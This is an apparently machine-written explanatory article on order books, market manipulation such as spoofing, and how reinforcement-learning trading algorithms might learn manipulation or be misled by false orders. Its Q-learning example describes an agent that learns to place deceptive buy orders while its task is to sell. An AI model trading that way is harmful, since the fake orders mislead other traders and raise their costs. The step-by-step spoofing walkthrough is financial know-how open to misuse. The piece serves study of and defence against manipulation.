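# Manipulative strategies learned by or aimed at trading algorithms

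## Order books, trading algorithms and reinforcement learning

A trading algorithm is a computer program that sends orders to a financial market without a person approving each one. A program that learns by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, may arrive at a manipulative strategy that nobody designed. For instance, it might learn spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand. Trading algorithms can also be exploited, because many of them react to market data in predictable ways. A trader or rival program that detects the pattern can mislead them with false orders or profit from trades they are bound to make.

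### The order book

Exchanges such as the NYSE and Nasdaq keep a limit order book for each share, which lists all unfilled offers to buy and sell it, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book until another order fills it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no set price and trades at once at the best price available. Suppose the book for a share looks like this (the numbers are invented).

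| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 800 |
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.01 | 600 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 700 |

The best bid, the highest price any buyer offers, is $10.01, and the best ask, the lowest price any seller asks, is $10.03. The gap between them, called the spread, is two cents. Traders often treat the midpoint, $10.02, as the share's current price.

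Now a trader sends a limit order to sell 100 shares at $10.03. No buyer is bidding that much, so the order joins the book behind the 200 shares already waiting at that price. Another trader then sends a market order to buy 500 shares. The exchange fills it from the lowest-priced sell orders first and, at each price, from the oldest orders first. The buyer gets the 200 older shares at $10.03, then the first trader's 100, which completes the limit order, and then 200 of the 500 on offer at $10.04. The buyer pays an average of $10.034 a share. No shares are left at $10.03, so the best ask rises to $10.04 and the midpoint to $10.025.

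That rise is called price impact, the change in price that a trade causes. If new sellers soon fill the gap at $10.03, the impact is temporary and the next buyer is unaffected. But other traders may take a purchase of 500 shares as a sign that somebody knows good news, and raise their own offers, which makes the impact permanent. Either way, a bigger order has to take more of the higher-priced offers in the book, so it costs its owner more per share.

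Traders also read the book for hints about where the price will go next, and one of the commonest hints is the volume imbalance:

volume imbalance = (volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

The imbalance runs from −1, when nearly all the waiting volume is on the sell side, to +1, when nearly all of it is on the buy side. In the table it is (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5, which many traders would read as a sign that the price is about to rise. When the limit order to sell 100 shares joined the book, the imbalance fell to (600 − 300) / (600 + 300), or about 0.33. The order had this effect as soon as it arrived, well before it traded, and would have had it even if its owner had cancelled the order a second later.

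### Kinds of trading algorithm

Firms use trading algorithms mainly to execute large orders, to make markets and to predict prices. A pension fund that wants a million shares would drive up the price if it bought them with a single market order. Instead, it gives the whole order, called the metaorder, to an execution algorithm, often its broker's, which splits it into many small "child" orders and spreads them over time. The fund's managers have already decided to buy, so the algorithm decides only when and how. A common benchmark for the result is the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in the market during that period, weighted by trade size.

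A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread. In the book above, one who buys a share at $10.01 and sells it at $10.03 makes two cents. But customers do not arrive in matching pairs. After a run of buyers, the market maker's inventory, the amount of the asset it holds, may be minus 500 shares, and it then loses money whenever the price rises. A market-making algorithm therefore keeps adjusting its two prices to attract trades that bring the inventory back towards zero. It also has to guard against customers with better information.

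Price-predicting algorithms forecast where a price will be in a second or a minute and trade on the forecast. Other kinds of trading algorithm also use prediction as a component, which confuses most discussion of "AI trading". *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, gives the example of a program that buys whenever it expects a higher price one second from now. The expectation may come from a rule of thumb written down by experienced traders, or from a statistical model with a thousand inputs, trained on past data. The trading rule is the same in both cases, because a programmer wrote it. The regulator calls the second version "implicitly" based on machine learning. In an "explicitly" machine-learning algorithm, the learned model chooses the action, so the programmer does not know in advance what the algorithm will do.

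### What firms use in live trading

Nobody outside the firms has complete information on the algorithms they use. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, notes that researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms. The available evidence consists of a handful of surveys, regulators' general descriptions and the banks' own announcements.

The most detailed study of the programs is still the one published by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, in 2022. The AFM sent questionnaires to a sample of high-frequency firms, mostly market makers and firms that trade on price differences between related assets, and then interviewed their specialists. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of it was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a known quantity, here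 a price. The models used hundreds or thousands of inputs, including volume imbalance, and hard-coded rules determined how the algorithms acted on the forecasts. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward, but most agreed that it might become useful. The AFM warned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general, and the findings are now four years old.

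Later surveys cover more firms in much less depth. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's markets regulator, covers 728 responses from financial firms in late 2025. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Nearly half of the 836 were still in development. Less than a week before presenting these figures, ESMA had cited the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading to justify a passage on AI in its guidance to supervisors. The survey's sample may help explain the difference. Most respondents were small, and only eight were Dutch, so the survey can't have reached many of the firms that the AFM had studied. Answers may also depend on how the questions are worded, since the AFM had noticed that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading and then agree that a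 learned model supplied its price forecasts.

FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body whose members are market participants, describes AI mostly as supplying inputs (price forecasts, estimates of how easily an asset will trade) to larger systems that run on ordinary code under human supervision. The members have an interest in appearing well controlled, but *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch regulator AFM, also reports that fully autonomous trading is not widespread. It describes more use of self-learning models in execution and in market makers' forecasts than AFM saw in 2022, but gives no counts.

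The documented cases of reinforcement learning in trading are banks' execution algorithms. Royal Bank of Canada uses one called Aiden for clients' share orders, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, reported from a conference that JPMorgan had used reinforcement learning to train LOXM, a system that places limit orders. In 2019 the bank launched DNA, a currency tool that used the technique to judge individual order placements, according to The TRADE. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later dropped the tool because it was too complex and too hard to interpret, and switched to simpler models that it could explain to clients.

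Claims that go beyond this are conjecture, though some of it is well informed. FMSB describes two hypothetical dealers whose reinforcement-learning agents make markets in corporate bonds. One of its concerns is that such an agent might discover the benefit of placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. In its first study, the AFM thought it likely that a reinforcement-learning trader would learn to manipulate, partly because of talks with academics, but it had not examined one. Firms keep their methods secret, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists.

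### Reinforcement learning

RBC Borealis, the Canadian bank's AI research arm, has described Aiden in enough detail to show the parts of a reinforcement-learning system. At each step the program, called the agent, receives a state, which describes its current situation. Aiden's state consists of several hundred numbers. Some summarise the order book, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between bids and asks, and others record Aiden's own recent behaviour and how many shares it still has to trade. The agent then chooses an action from a fixed list. Aiden's actions are degrees of urgency, from trading at once against orders on the other side of the book to doing nothing or withdrawing orders already placed, and a separate program turns the choice into orders. The action changes the market slightly, and the agent eventually receives a reward, which is a single number. Aiden's reward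 depends on how its prices compare with the volume-weighted average price, which is not known until the period ends.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Aiden's policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every action, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more probable. Aiden trains in a simulated market built from historical data, because years of costly mistakes in the real one would be unacceptable.

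Q-learning is a simpler method that does without a network, and Goldstein and his co-authors use it in their market experiments. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number is its current estimate of all the reward to come if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

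Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest table entry for that state over all available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate of the step's value and the table's previous estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent corrects in each update. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally tries another because otherwise it would never learn what the alternatives are worth. Goldstein explains that this exploration usually becomes rarer as training goes on.

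In a simple example, an agent has to sell 100 shares when the best bid is $10.01 and the best ask is $10.03. Its reward is the money it gets above $10.00 a share, so it earns $1 by selling at $10.01 and $3 by selling at $10.03. To keep the table small, the example has only two states before the sale: "even", when about as many shares wait at the best bid as at the best ask, and "buy-heavy", when many more wait at the best bid. After some training, the entry for selling at once in the even state is 1.00. The highest entry in the buy-heavy state is 3.00, for offering the shares at $10.03, because buyers have tended to accept that price in that state. The entry for placing a large buy order in the even state is 0.50, left over from early random trials.

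The agent now explores and places that buy order at $10.01. Nothing trades, so r is 0. But the order itself has tipped the book into the buy-heavy state. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new entry is

0.50 + 0.1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 3.00 − 0.50 ] = 0.72

Two more steps of the same kind bring the value of placing a buy order in the even state to 0.92 and then to 1.10. Because this exceeds the 1.00 for selling at once, the agent from then on usually places a buy order in that state, although its task is to sell. The buy order earned nothing itself, and its value comes from the state it leads to.

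The habit lasts if other traders keep responding to the buy order, because the rewards then continue and the entry of 3.00 stays high. If they ignore the order, nobody takes the offer at $10.03, and both the entry and the value of placing the buy order first will fall. Somebody may also sell into the buy order, which leaves the agent with more shares to sell.

The agent receives only states and rewards. Its table does not record whether an order was sincere or lawful, so to the agent a forbidden strategy differs from a permitted one only in what it earns. The AFM writes that a model that discovers spoofing "merely learns that it works". To prevent this, a designer has to remove the action from the list, subtract a penalty from the reward, or block the orders before they reach the exchange. The AFM doubts that penalties remove the behaviour completely, and adds that later training can weaken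 them. The standard checks FMSB lists for blocking orders are limits on price, order size and total position, and a buy order of ordinary size would pass all of them. FMSB therefore also asks for controls that detect prohibited trading patterns. To build such a control, a firm needs a definition of what is prohibited.

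## What separates manipulation from ordinary trading

Economists and lawyers have never agreed on a definition of market manipulation. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, jokes that there may be more definitions than people who have written on the subject. The practices are easier to describe than to define.

### The main practices

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2015) lists examples of manipulation, many under the names traders use. Manipulators use orders they do not want filled, real trades or false information, and most of what they do resembles something lawful.

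| Means | Practice | What the manipulator does | Lawful look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Spoofing | Places a large order, intending to cancel it, to get a better price on the other side of the book | A market maker cancels its offers when the price moves |
| Orders | Layering | Spoofs with several orders at successive prices | A market maker offers shares at several prices |
| Orders | Quote stuffing | Sends masses of orders and cancellations to confuse other traders, slow them down or hide a strategy | A market maker updates its offers rapidly on a busy day |
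| Trades | Pinging | Sends small orders to find out whether a large hidden order is waiting | An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones |
| Trades | Momentum ignition | Starts or speeds up a price trend, then trades with those who join it | A trader buys on good news and sells once others have reacted |
| Trades | Marking the close | Trades just before the close to move the closing price | A fund that needs the closing price trades just before the close |
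| Information | Pump-and-dump | Buys shares, spreads false good news and sells after the price rises | A shareholder is honestly too optimistic in public |
| Trades or information | Benchmark manipulation | Moves a published reference price or rate | A bank trades when the benchmark is set because clients want that price |

A benchmark such as a share's closing price comes from trades, so a manipulator has to trade to move it. LIBOR, a former interest-rate benchmark, was an average of rates that banks reported, so a bank could move it with a false report. Verstein notes in *Benchmark Manipulation* that industrial contracts, derivatives and even statutes refer to benchmarks directly. A small change in a benchmark can therefore alter many payments.

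Pirrong uses an older classification by the economists Allen and Gale, which has a class for actions that affect an asset's value but none for orders. In their example, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its shares short (sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less), announced that its mills would close, bought the shares back after the price fell, and reopened the mills. A trading algorithm that can only send orders to an exchange cannot close a mill or spread a rumour, so it can manipulate only through its orders and trades.

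### A spoof, step by step

*Spoofing and its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2022) divides a spoof into three steps. The order book shown earlier has 600 shares at the best bid of $10.01, 200 at the best ask of $10.03 and 500 at $10.04. Suppose a trader wants to buy 300 shares without paying the ask.

1. The trader places a limit order to buy 300 shares at $10.01, which joins the queue behind the 600 already there. The volume imbalance is now (900 − 200) / (900 + 200), or about 0.64.
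2. The trader places limit orders to sell 3,000 shares at $10.03. The imbalance drops to (900 − 3,200) / (900 + 3,200), or about −0.56, and market makers react as if bad news had arrived. They cancel their own bids at $10.01, which moves the trader's bid to the front of the queue. They would also like to start offering shares at $10.01, but US rules do not allow that while anyone is still bidding that price. One of them therefore clears the last bid away by selling the trader 300 shares.
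3. The trader cancels the sell orders.

The trader has paid $3,003. A market order for 300 shares would have cost $3,010, because it would have taken 200 shares at $10.03 and 100 at $10.04.

The spoofer usually then does the reverse. Once the book has returned to normal, the spoofer offers the 300 shares at $10.03 and places false orders to buy 3,000 at $10.01. Other traders expect the price to rise, so they withdraw their offers and buy the 300 shares. The two spoofs earn the spread, 300 × $0.02 = $6 before fees, and the market makers on the other side lose the same amount. A thousand such pairs a day would bring in $6,000. According to Fox and his co-authors, some spoofers make tens of millions of dollars a year.

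The spoofer's main risk is that someone will fill the false orders before the spoofer cancels them. If a big buyer takes all 3,000 shares at $10.03, each cent the price then rises costs the spoofer $30, or the profit from five pairs. Placing the false orders at $10.04 is safer because 700 genuine shares would have to trade first, but anyone who looks only at the best bid and ask won't see them.

### Lawful look-alikes

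Each of the three steps is acceptable by itself, and Fox and his co-authors describe them all as central to an efficient market. Market makers cancel most of their orders, because an offer that was sensible a second ago may lose money after the price moves. Exchange guidance summarised in Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* allows traders to cancel when market conditions change, provided there are no other signs of disruptive trading. A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence of spoofing. A partial fill does little to show that an order was genuine, since a spoofer's false order may trade by accident. The same guidance treats a partial fill as a sign of good faith but not as a defence.

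Deception alone may not separate a spoof from ordinary trading, since an execution algorithm that splits a pension fund's order into hundreds of pieces also hides information that other traders would want. Kyle and Viswanathan (2009), in a talk called *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, even defend bluffing. Their example is a trader with good news about a company who mixes a few sales into a programme of buying so that others don't catch on. They class this as benign because it may slightly increase liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and because the extra profit rewards research. A spoof order seems worse to most people because it signals an interest in trading that its owner does not have. The bluffer's sales are misleading in a similar way, although the bluffer does sell the shares.

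Trades that raise a price are even harder to classify. A fund that thinks a share is undervalued buys it, which pushes up the price, and sells once the market agrees with its view. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, compare this with "naked open market manipulation", in which a trader buys and resells only because the buying will raise the price more than the selling lowers it. The two can look the same to an outsider. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg think the conditions this manipulation needs are fairly rare, and would punish it only if there is proof that the trader had good reason to expect those conditions.

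The same article gives an example with unusually clear conditions. Some companies have issued bonds that convert into shares at the share price on the day of conversion. Suppose an investor has such a bond with a face value of $250,000, and the shares trade at $10. The investor sells 50,000 shares short, which drives the price down to $5, and receives an average of $7.50 a share, or $375,000 in total. At $5 a share, the bond converts into 50,000 shares, which the investor uses to repay the borrowed ones. The investor has turned a $250,000 bond into $375,000 because the short selling moved the price but the repayment did not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accused two brothers of doing this to a company called Sedona. It had recordings of them telling their agents to "clobber" the stock. Without the recordings, the brothers could more easily have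 said that they thought Sedona was overpriced.

Small trades that look harmless individually may be part of a manipulative strategy. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg also discuss a study by the economist Adam Clark-Joseph of eight high-frequency traders in S&P 500 futures. All eight regularly lost money on small orders that traded immediately, and at times made considerable profits on large ones. Clark-Joseph thinks the small orders were tests. If few sell offers were waiting and they did not refill after a small purchase, and the algorithm also expected other buyers soon, it bought aggressively and resold to them. All these orders were real and carried a risk of loss. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg suspect manipulation because the profit depends on buying when that moves the price a lot and selling when it doesn't. However, the evidence is indirect, and testing the market before a large trade can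 also be ordinary research.

### The case for intent

If lawful and unlawful traders can leave identical records, the difference between them must lie outside the record. *Has The Law Of Manipulation Lost Its Moorings* quotes the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, as saying that intent "separates otherwise lawful business conduct from unlawful manipulative activity". Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg support this with the example of a trader who buys and sells for unrelated reasons and happens to trade when the price responds unevenly. The trader profits, and the pattern of trades matches a manipulator's, but few people would want to punish it.

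Software that detects spoofs by conduct in a simulated market is only weak evidence against this argument. Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, trained a program on 10.8 million simulated orders, of which 43,877 were spoofs. It flagged almost no innocent orders, and its false-negative rate was about 1.4%. But the simulated market had only 1,000 traders with views on the asset's value, 100 who followed buying or selling pressure, and one spoofer. It had no market makers who place and cancel large orders for legitimate reasons, so the program wasn't tested on the innocent orders that are hardest to distinguish from spoofs.

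Intent is less helpful when a trader has mixed motives. A market maker with 3,000 unwanted shares might offer them all at $10.03 while bidding for 300 at $10.01. These orders are identical to the spoofer's, but this market maker would be content to see the large one filled. US law defines spoofing by an intent to cancel before execution, so a market maker without that intent is not spoofing, even if it knows that the large offer will attract sellers to its bid. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg ask whether any portion of the trading has no purpose except to move the price, which helps a little here. If the market maker had wanted to sell only 500 shares, they could ask why it offered the other 2,500.

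It is also still disputed whether a foreseeable price distortion counts as manipulation when nobody aimed to cause it. Pirrong mentions a lawsuit against the owners of aluminium warehouses, which allegedly slowed deliveries to earn more from storage. The owners replied that even if the delays affected the price of aluminium futures, that was not their purpose.

### Effect and economic purpose

Fletcher (2019), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, argues that intent alone is not enough to identify manipulation, because regulators who rely on it never explain how trades that look legitimate hurt the market. Fletcher would also require proof of harm, either to the accuracy of prices or to the fairness of the market, and would look for warning signs such as a trader who dominates the market or unusually volatile prices. The CFTC faced this objection in 2018, when a court rejected its case against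 the trading firm DRW because the agency had not shown that the firm's conduct produced an artificial price.

Pirrong similarly distinguishes moving a price from distorting it. A well-informed buyer moves the price closer to what the asset is worth, which is useful. A manipulator pushes it away from its competitive level, but nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been. In a corner, where one trader gains control of the available supply of a commodity, economists can at least compare the price with prices for later delivery or in other places. The effect of a two-cent spoof that lasts a second is much harder to measure. Most of the harm from spoofing comes from other traders' precautions. Large orders normally carry information, so when some of them are false, market makers become worse at spotting well-informed customers, lose more to them and widen their spreads to compensate.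 This harm comes from spoofing as a general practice, and a court could hardly trace it to one spoof.

Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would reserve the label for schemes intended to make prices less accurate and markets less liquid. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg object that a scheme could seriously damage liquidity and still escape the label because it made prices slightly more accurate. Surprisingly, the two-part test also leads Kyle and Viswanathan, in their talk, to list "fishing for stops" as benign, because it may spread liquidity more evenly across prices. Fishing for stops means pushing a price to a level that triggers other traders' automatic orders, and it comes close to the momentum ignition on the European list. Kyle and Viswanathan, Fletcher, and Pirrong would all keep intent in some form and use effects to narrow the definition.

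Perdue (1987), in *Manipulation of Futures Markets*, defines conduct as manipulative if it would make no economic sense without its effect on the market price. Applying this test doesn't require guessing the trader's thoughts or estimating the correct price. The spoofer's sell orders are manipulative under this test because a trader who wants to buy has no use for them except to lower the price.

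Marking the close shows how useful the test can be. Suppose a trader whose contract pays the closing price of 10,000 shares buys shares just before the close. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg think it would be "highly coincidental" for a trader with such an interest to buy at that moment for an innocent reason, but Kyle and Viswanathan describe such a reason. When the contract expires, the trader loses the exposure to the share price and may buy 10,000 shares to keep it. If the buying raises the close by one cent, the trader gains $100 on the contract but pays about $100 more for the shares, so pushing the price gains nothing. A trader who buys only 2,000 shares and gets the same one-cent rise gains $100 and pays about $20 extra. The second purchase loses money by itself but is profitable because of the contract. Ledgerwood and Carpenter, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*,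 call the losing trade the trigger, the price it moves the nexus, and the position that benefits the target.

Perdue's test still makes mistakes. The bluffer's sales fail it, because they make sense only if they affect what others will pay. A fund may also sell at a poor price because its clients want their money back, so a loss does not prove manipulation. But the test has a clear advantage for trading algorithms because it does not depend on a state of mind. The Q-learning agent that learned to place a buy order before selling 100 shares would fail it, since the buy order was worth placing only because other traders responded.

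Even with human traders, investigators usually have to infer purpose from conduct. One large order that is cancelled after a small trade on the other side proves little. Fox and colleagues, writing on spoofing, would accept a repeated pattern of such orders as sufficient evidence, especially if the trader reliably bought at the bid and then sold at the ask. An algorithm that had learned to spoof by itself would leave the same pattern, so the pattern alone could not show that a person had chosen the strategy.

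## Why algorithms that read the order book can be deceived

Spoofing works only if other traders react to the false orders. Many trading algorithms do, usually because the order book holds information about supply and demand that they couldn't get from their own data. This information is useful because most waiting orders come from traders who are willing to trade at the listed price. An algorithm that uses it makes better offers than one that ignores it when the orders are genuine, but the same calculation leads it to pay too much or sell too cheaply when some are false.

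### A simulated market with a spoofer

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) measures this gain and loss in a simulated market where 28 or 65 traders buy and sell a single asset over 10,000 time steps. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and traders observe it with some error. They also differ in how much they want to own the asset, which gives them reasons to trade. Each trader returns about once every 200 steps, withdraws any unfilled order and places a new one for a single unit.

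Some traders make no forecasts from the book, though they may accept the best price on offer. They estimate the asset's value from their own observations and add a random profit margin. Economists call this strategy "zero intelligence", and false orders cannot mislead it directly. The other traders, the book readers, use "heuristic belief learning". They keep a record of recent orders and estimate from it how likely an order at each price is to trade. For a buyer, the estimate is

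chance of trading at price P = (T + S) / (T + S + R)

Here T is the number of recent buy orders at P or lower that traded, S is the number of sell orders at P or lower, and R is the number of buy orders at P or higher that did not trade. The buyer picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is this chance multiplied by the difference between the asset's worth to the buyer and P.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book reader values a share at $10.10 and is choosing between bids of $10.00 and $10.02. At $10.00, T + S is 10 and R is 5, so the chance of trading is 10/15 and the expected gain is 6.7 cents. At $10.02, T + S is 12 and R is 4, so the chance is 12/16 and the expected gain is 6 cents. The reader bids $10.00 because that bid has the higher expected gain.

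Now a spoofer bids for 200 shares at $10.01. The longer an order waits, the more it counts as a failure, and after a while this one counts as 100 failed bids. R at $10.00 rises to 105, the chance of trading there drops to 10/115, and the expected gain falls to 0.9 cents. The estimate for $10.02 does not change, because that price is above the false order. The reader now bids $10.02. Wang and colleagues liken spoofing to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model err.

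The simulated spoofer bids for 200 units just below the best bid, in a book that normally holds only 12 or 30 units per side. The false order never trades, because the spoofer moves it instantly whenever the best bid changes and everyone else trades one unit at a time, but a real spoofer's order might.

Wang and colleagues let the traders' incentives determine how many of them read the book. They gave the traders eleven strategies, seven that ignored the book and four that read it, and ran thousands of simulations for each combination they examined. They then searched for an equilibrium, a mixture of strategies in which no trader could earn more by switching to another of the eleven. To keep the search manageable, they approximated the full market as a game with four or five players. They repeated this for nine kinds of market, which differed in how much the asset's value jumped and how accurately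 traders observed it.

Without a spoofer, book readers appeared in equilibrium in all nine of the larger markets and seven of the nine smaller ones. They generally made the market more efficient. In a small market with a stable value and accurate observations, traders achieved 99% of the possible gains from trade when they could read the book, and 92% when Wang and colleagues removed the option. But in two large markets with very inaccurate observations, traders did slightly better when they couldn't read the book.

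Next, Wang and colleagues added the spoofer while everyone else kept the same strategy. Prices rose in every market that had book readers. In the smaller markets, the book readers together lost 184 on average and the other traders gained 19, out of total gains of around 18,000. In the larger ones, the book readers lost 238 and the others gained 40, out of around 43,000. Total gains fell because the asset ended up less often with the traders who valued it most. The spoofer made no real trades in this test, so none of the loss went to it.

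In another test, the spoofer bought one unit, placed false orders to raise the price and then sold. It earned 206.1 on average in the smaller markets, compared with 201.8 when it made the same trades without false orders. In the larger markets, it earned 50.5, compared with 46.3.

### Why traders keep reading the book

When the traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer of them read the book, but in most markets some still did. Eight of the nine larger markets still had an equilibrium in which 29% to 80% of traders read it. A trader who stops reading avoids being misled by false orders but also loses the information in honest ones. The remaining readers also lose less when others stop, since traders who ignore the book help pull the price back.

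In the ninth large market, the only equilibrium found had no traders who read the order book. Total gains from trade there were about 5% lower than without spoofing, whereas the loss in most other markets was around 1% or less. Spoofing may therefore do the most damage when it makes traders stop reading the book altogether.

The book readers in these simulations never consider that an order might be false, but *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that spoofing can survive even if its victims know exactly how common it is. In the paper's model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and some traders know which. A market maker sets prices to break even on average. Honest traders whose needs have changed cancel some orders, spoofers cancel others, and the market maker cannot tell these cancellations apart.

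Suppose half of all traders know the asset's value. A buy order then raises the market maker's estimate of that value from 0 to 0.5, so a trader who simply buys pays 0.5. A spoofer who wants to buy instead places a sell order, cancels it and then buys. The market maker can't tell whether these orders came from one spoofer who wanted to buy all along, which would make the expected value 0.5, or from two unrelated traders whose opposite signals cancel out, which would make it 0. If the probability that they came from a spoofer is 40%, the market maker charges 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is 0.3 less than the spoofer would have paid by simply buying.

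The saving shrinks as spoofing becomes more common, because cancelled orders then look more suspicious, but it doesn't disappear as long as some cancellations are honest. The market maker still breaks even on average because it widens the spread to cover its losses from being misled. Prices also become less accurate and more volatile. The model has no order book, only orders that traders can cancel, so its numbers don't carry over to real exchanges. Its main result probably does, in which case warning traders about spoofing will not be enough to stop it.

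### Evidence from real markets

Researchers rarely know who placed an order, which makes spoofing hard to study. For *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used complete order records from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found investors placing orders that had little chance of trading but made the book look very unbalanced under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time. According to Williams and Skrzypacz's summary, spoofing was more profitable when the exchange did not disclose prices. That makes sense, because traders who can't see an order's price can't discount it for being far from the market price. Spoofers mostly chose volatile shares in smaller companies.

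Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, used similar records for 127 Canadian shares in 2010 and 2011. They counted an order as a spoof if the trader had just placed a smaller order on the other side and cancelled the larger one within a second of the smaller one trading or being withdrawn. The order also had to meet some further conditions. On an average day, each share had about 128 attempted spoofs, and the smaller order traded in about five of them.

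To estimate the harm, they used twelve SEC announcements about market manipulation cases. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing fell in shares also listed in the United States, compared with shares listed only in Canada. From this difference, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raises the effective spread, which measures what traders actually pay, by 65%. The estimate assumes that the announcements affected these markets only by reducing spoofing, and it is too high if the announcements also discouraged other kinds of manipulation.

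In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) had no trader identities, so they looked for orders that a spoofer could have profited from. They trained a small neural network on a million orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The network uses the spread and the recent flow of orders, including their size and distance from the best price, to predict how the midpoint will move in the next second. Fabre and Challet labelled an order suspicious if they calculated that it would reduce the expected cost of a $100 trade on the other side of the book, after allowing for the risk that the order itself might trade.

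They applied this test to 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024 (the paper also gives the year as 2022). About 8.6 million of these orders were large (at least $4,500), and 31% of the large orders were suspicious.

| Large orders | Average size | Average distance from best price | Average price move in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | $25,291 | 7.45 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
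| Normal | $15,980 | 4.06 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Orders were labelled suspicious if they had any expected saving, and honest orders can move the price too, so the 31% does not measure how much spoofing took place. The larger price moves after suspicious orders are also weak confirmation, because the network selected orders that it predicted would move the price.

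None of the suspicious large orders was at the best price, which suggests that the usual measure of volume imbalance, calculated only from the best bid and ask, would miss most spoofing. Brogaard and his co-authors, however, counted a false buy order only if it was priced above the existing best bid, so the two studies may have measured largely separate practices.

### Liquidity

False orders have less effect in a market with plenty of genuine ones. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, added a market maker to a simulation like the one above, with 12 book readers, 12 traders who ignored the book and one spoofer. They varied liquidity by changing the market maker's spread and the gaps between its orders. The spoofer always placed a false order for 200 units and a genuine order to sell one. In one version it used reinforcement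 learning to learn what price to ask for that unit, but the false order was built in, so it did not discover spoofing.

Spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets. The best fixed asking price was 10 ticks (the smallest price steps) above the asset's estimated final value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid, where the spoofer made fewer sales but a much larger profit on each. The formula for the chance of trading helps explain why. The market maker's low-priced sell orders increase S, so low bids look more likely to succeed and book readers have less reason to raise their bids. Those orders also undercut the spoofer's own sell order.

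Williams and Skrzypacz, by contrast, expect spoofing to be most common at intermediate liquidity. In their model, informed traders make a market less liquid. Orders barely move the price if there are very few of these traders, while a cancelled sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious if there are very many. The algorithms that read the order book in the simulation by Gu and colleagues never treat orders as suspicious, which may explain the different result. The Canadian data partly support both views, since attempted spoofing peaked in shares with intermediate trading volume but generally increased with the effective spread.

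### Defences

An exchange could hide the prices where false orders are most effective. Wang and colleagues tested a "cloaking" rule that conceals one, two or four of the best prices on each side of the book. In the order book shown earlier, hiding one price on each side would leave $10.00 as the highest visible bid and $10.04 as the lowest visible ask. The rule reduced the price distortion and in some cases removed the incentive to spoof. Hiding one or two prices helped ordinary traders in two of the three kinds of market tested. In the third, where the asset's value changed sharply, it hurt them because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. A spoofer that tried to uncover the hidden prices generally gained too little to justify the effort and risk.

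In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills as many as it can at a single price. If it keeps the orders secret until then, manipulators have no visible book to distort, but honest traders also lose the information and have to wait. If it displays the orders and allows cancellations, false orders can still mislead traders.

Exchanges could also require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time, which would make false orders more likely to be filled. This would hurt market makers, who could no longer withdraw an offer when news arrives. A market maker offering 200 shares at $10.03 when their value jumps to $10.10 would lose $14 if a faster trader bought them. Market makers would widen their spreads to cover such losses. The rule would also do little about false orders far from the best price, which rarely trade. Cancellation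 fees have a similar drawback, since honest traders also cancel often. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq were cancelled.

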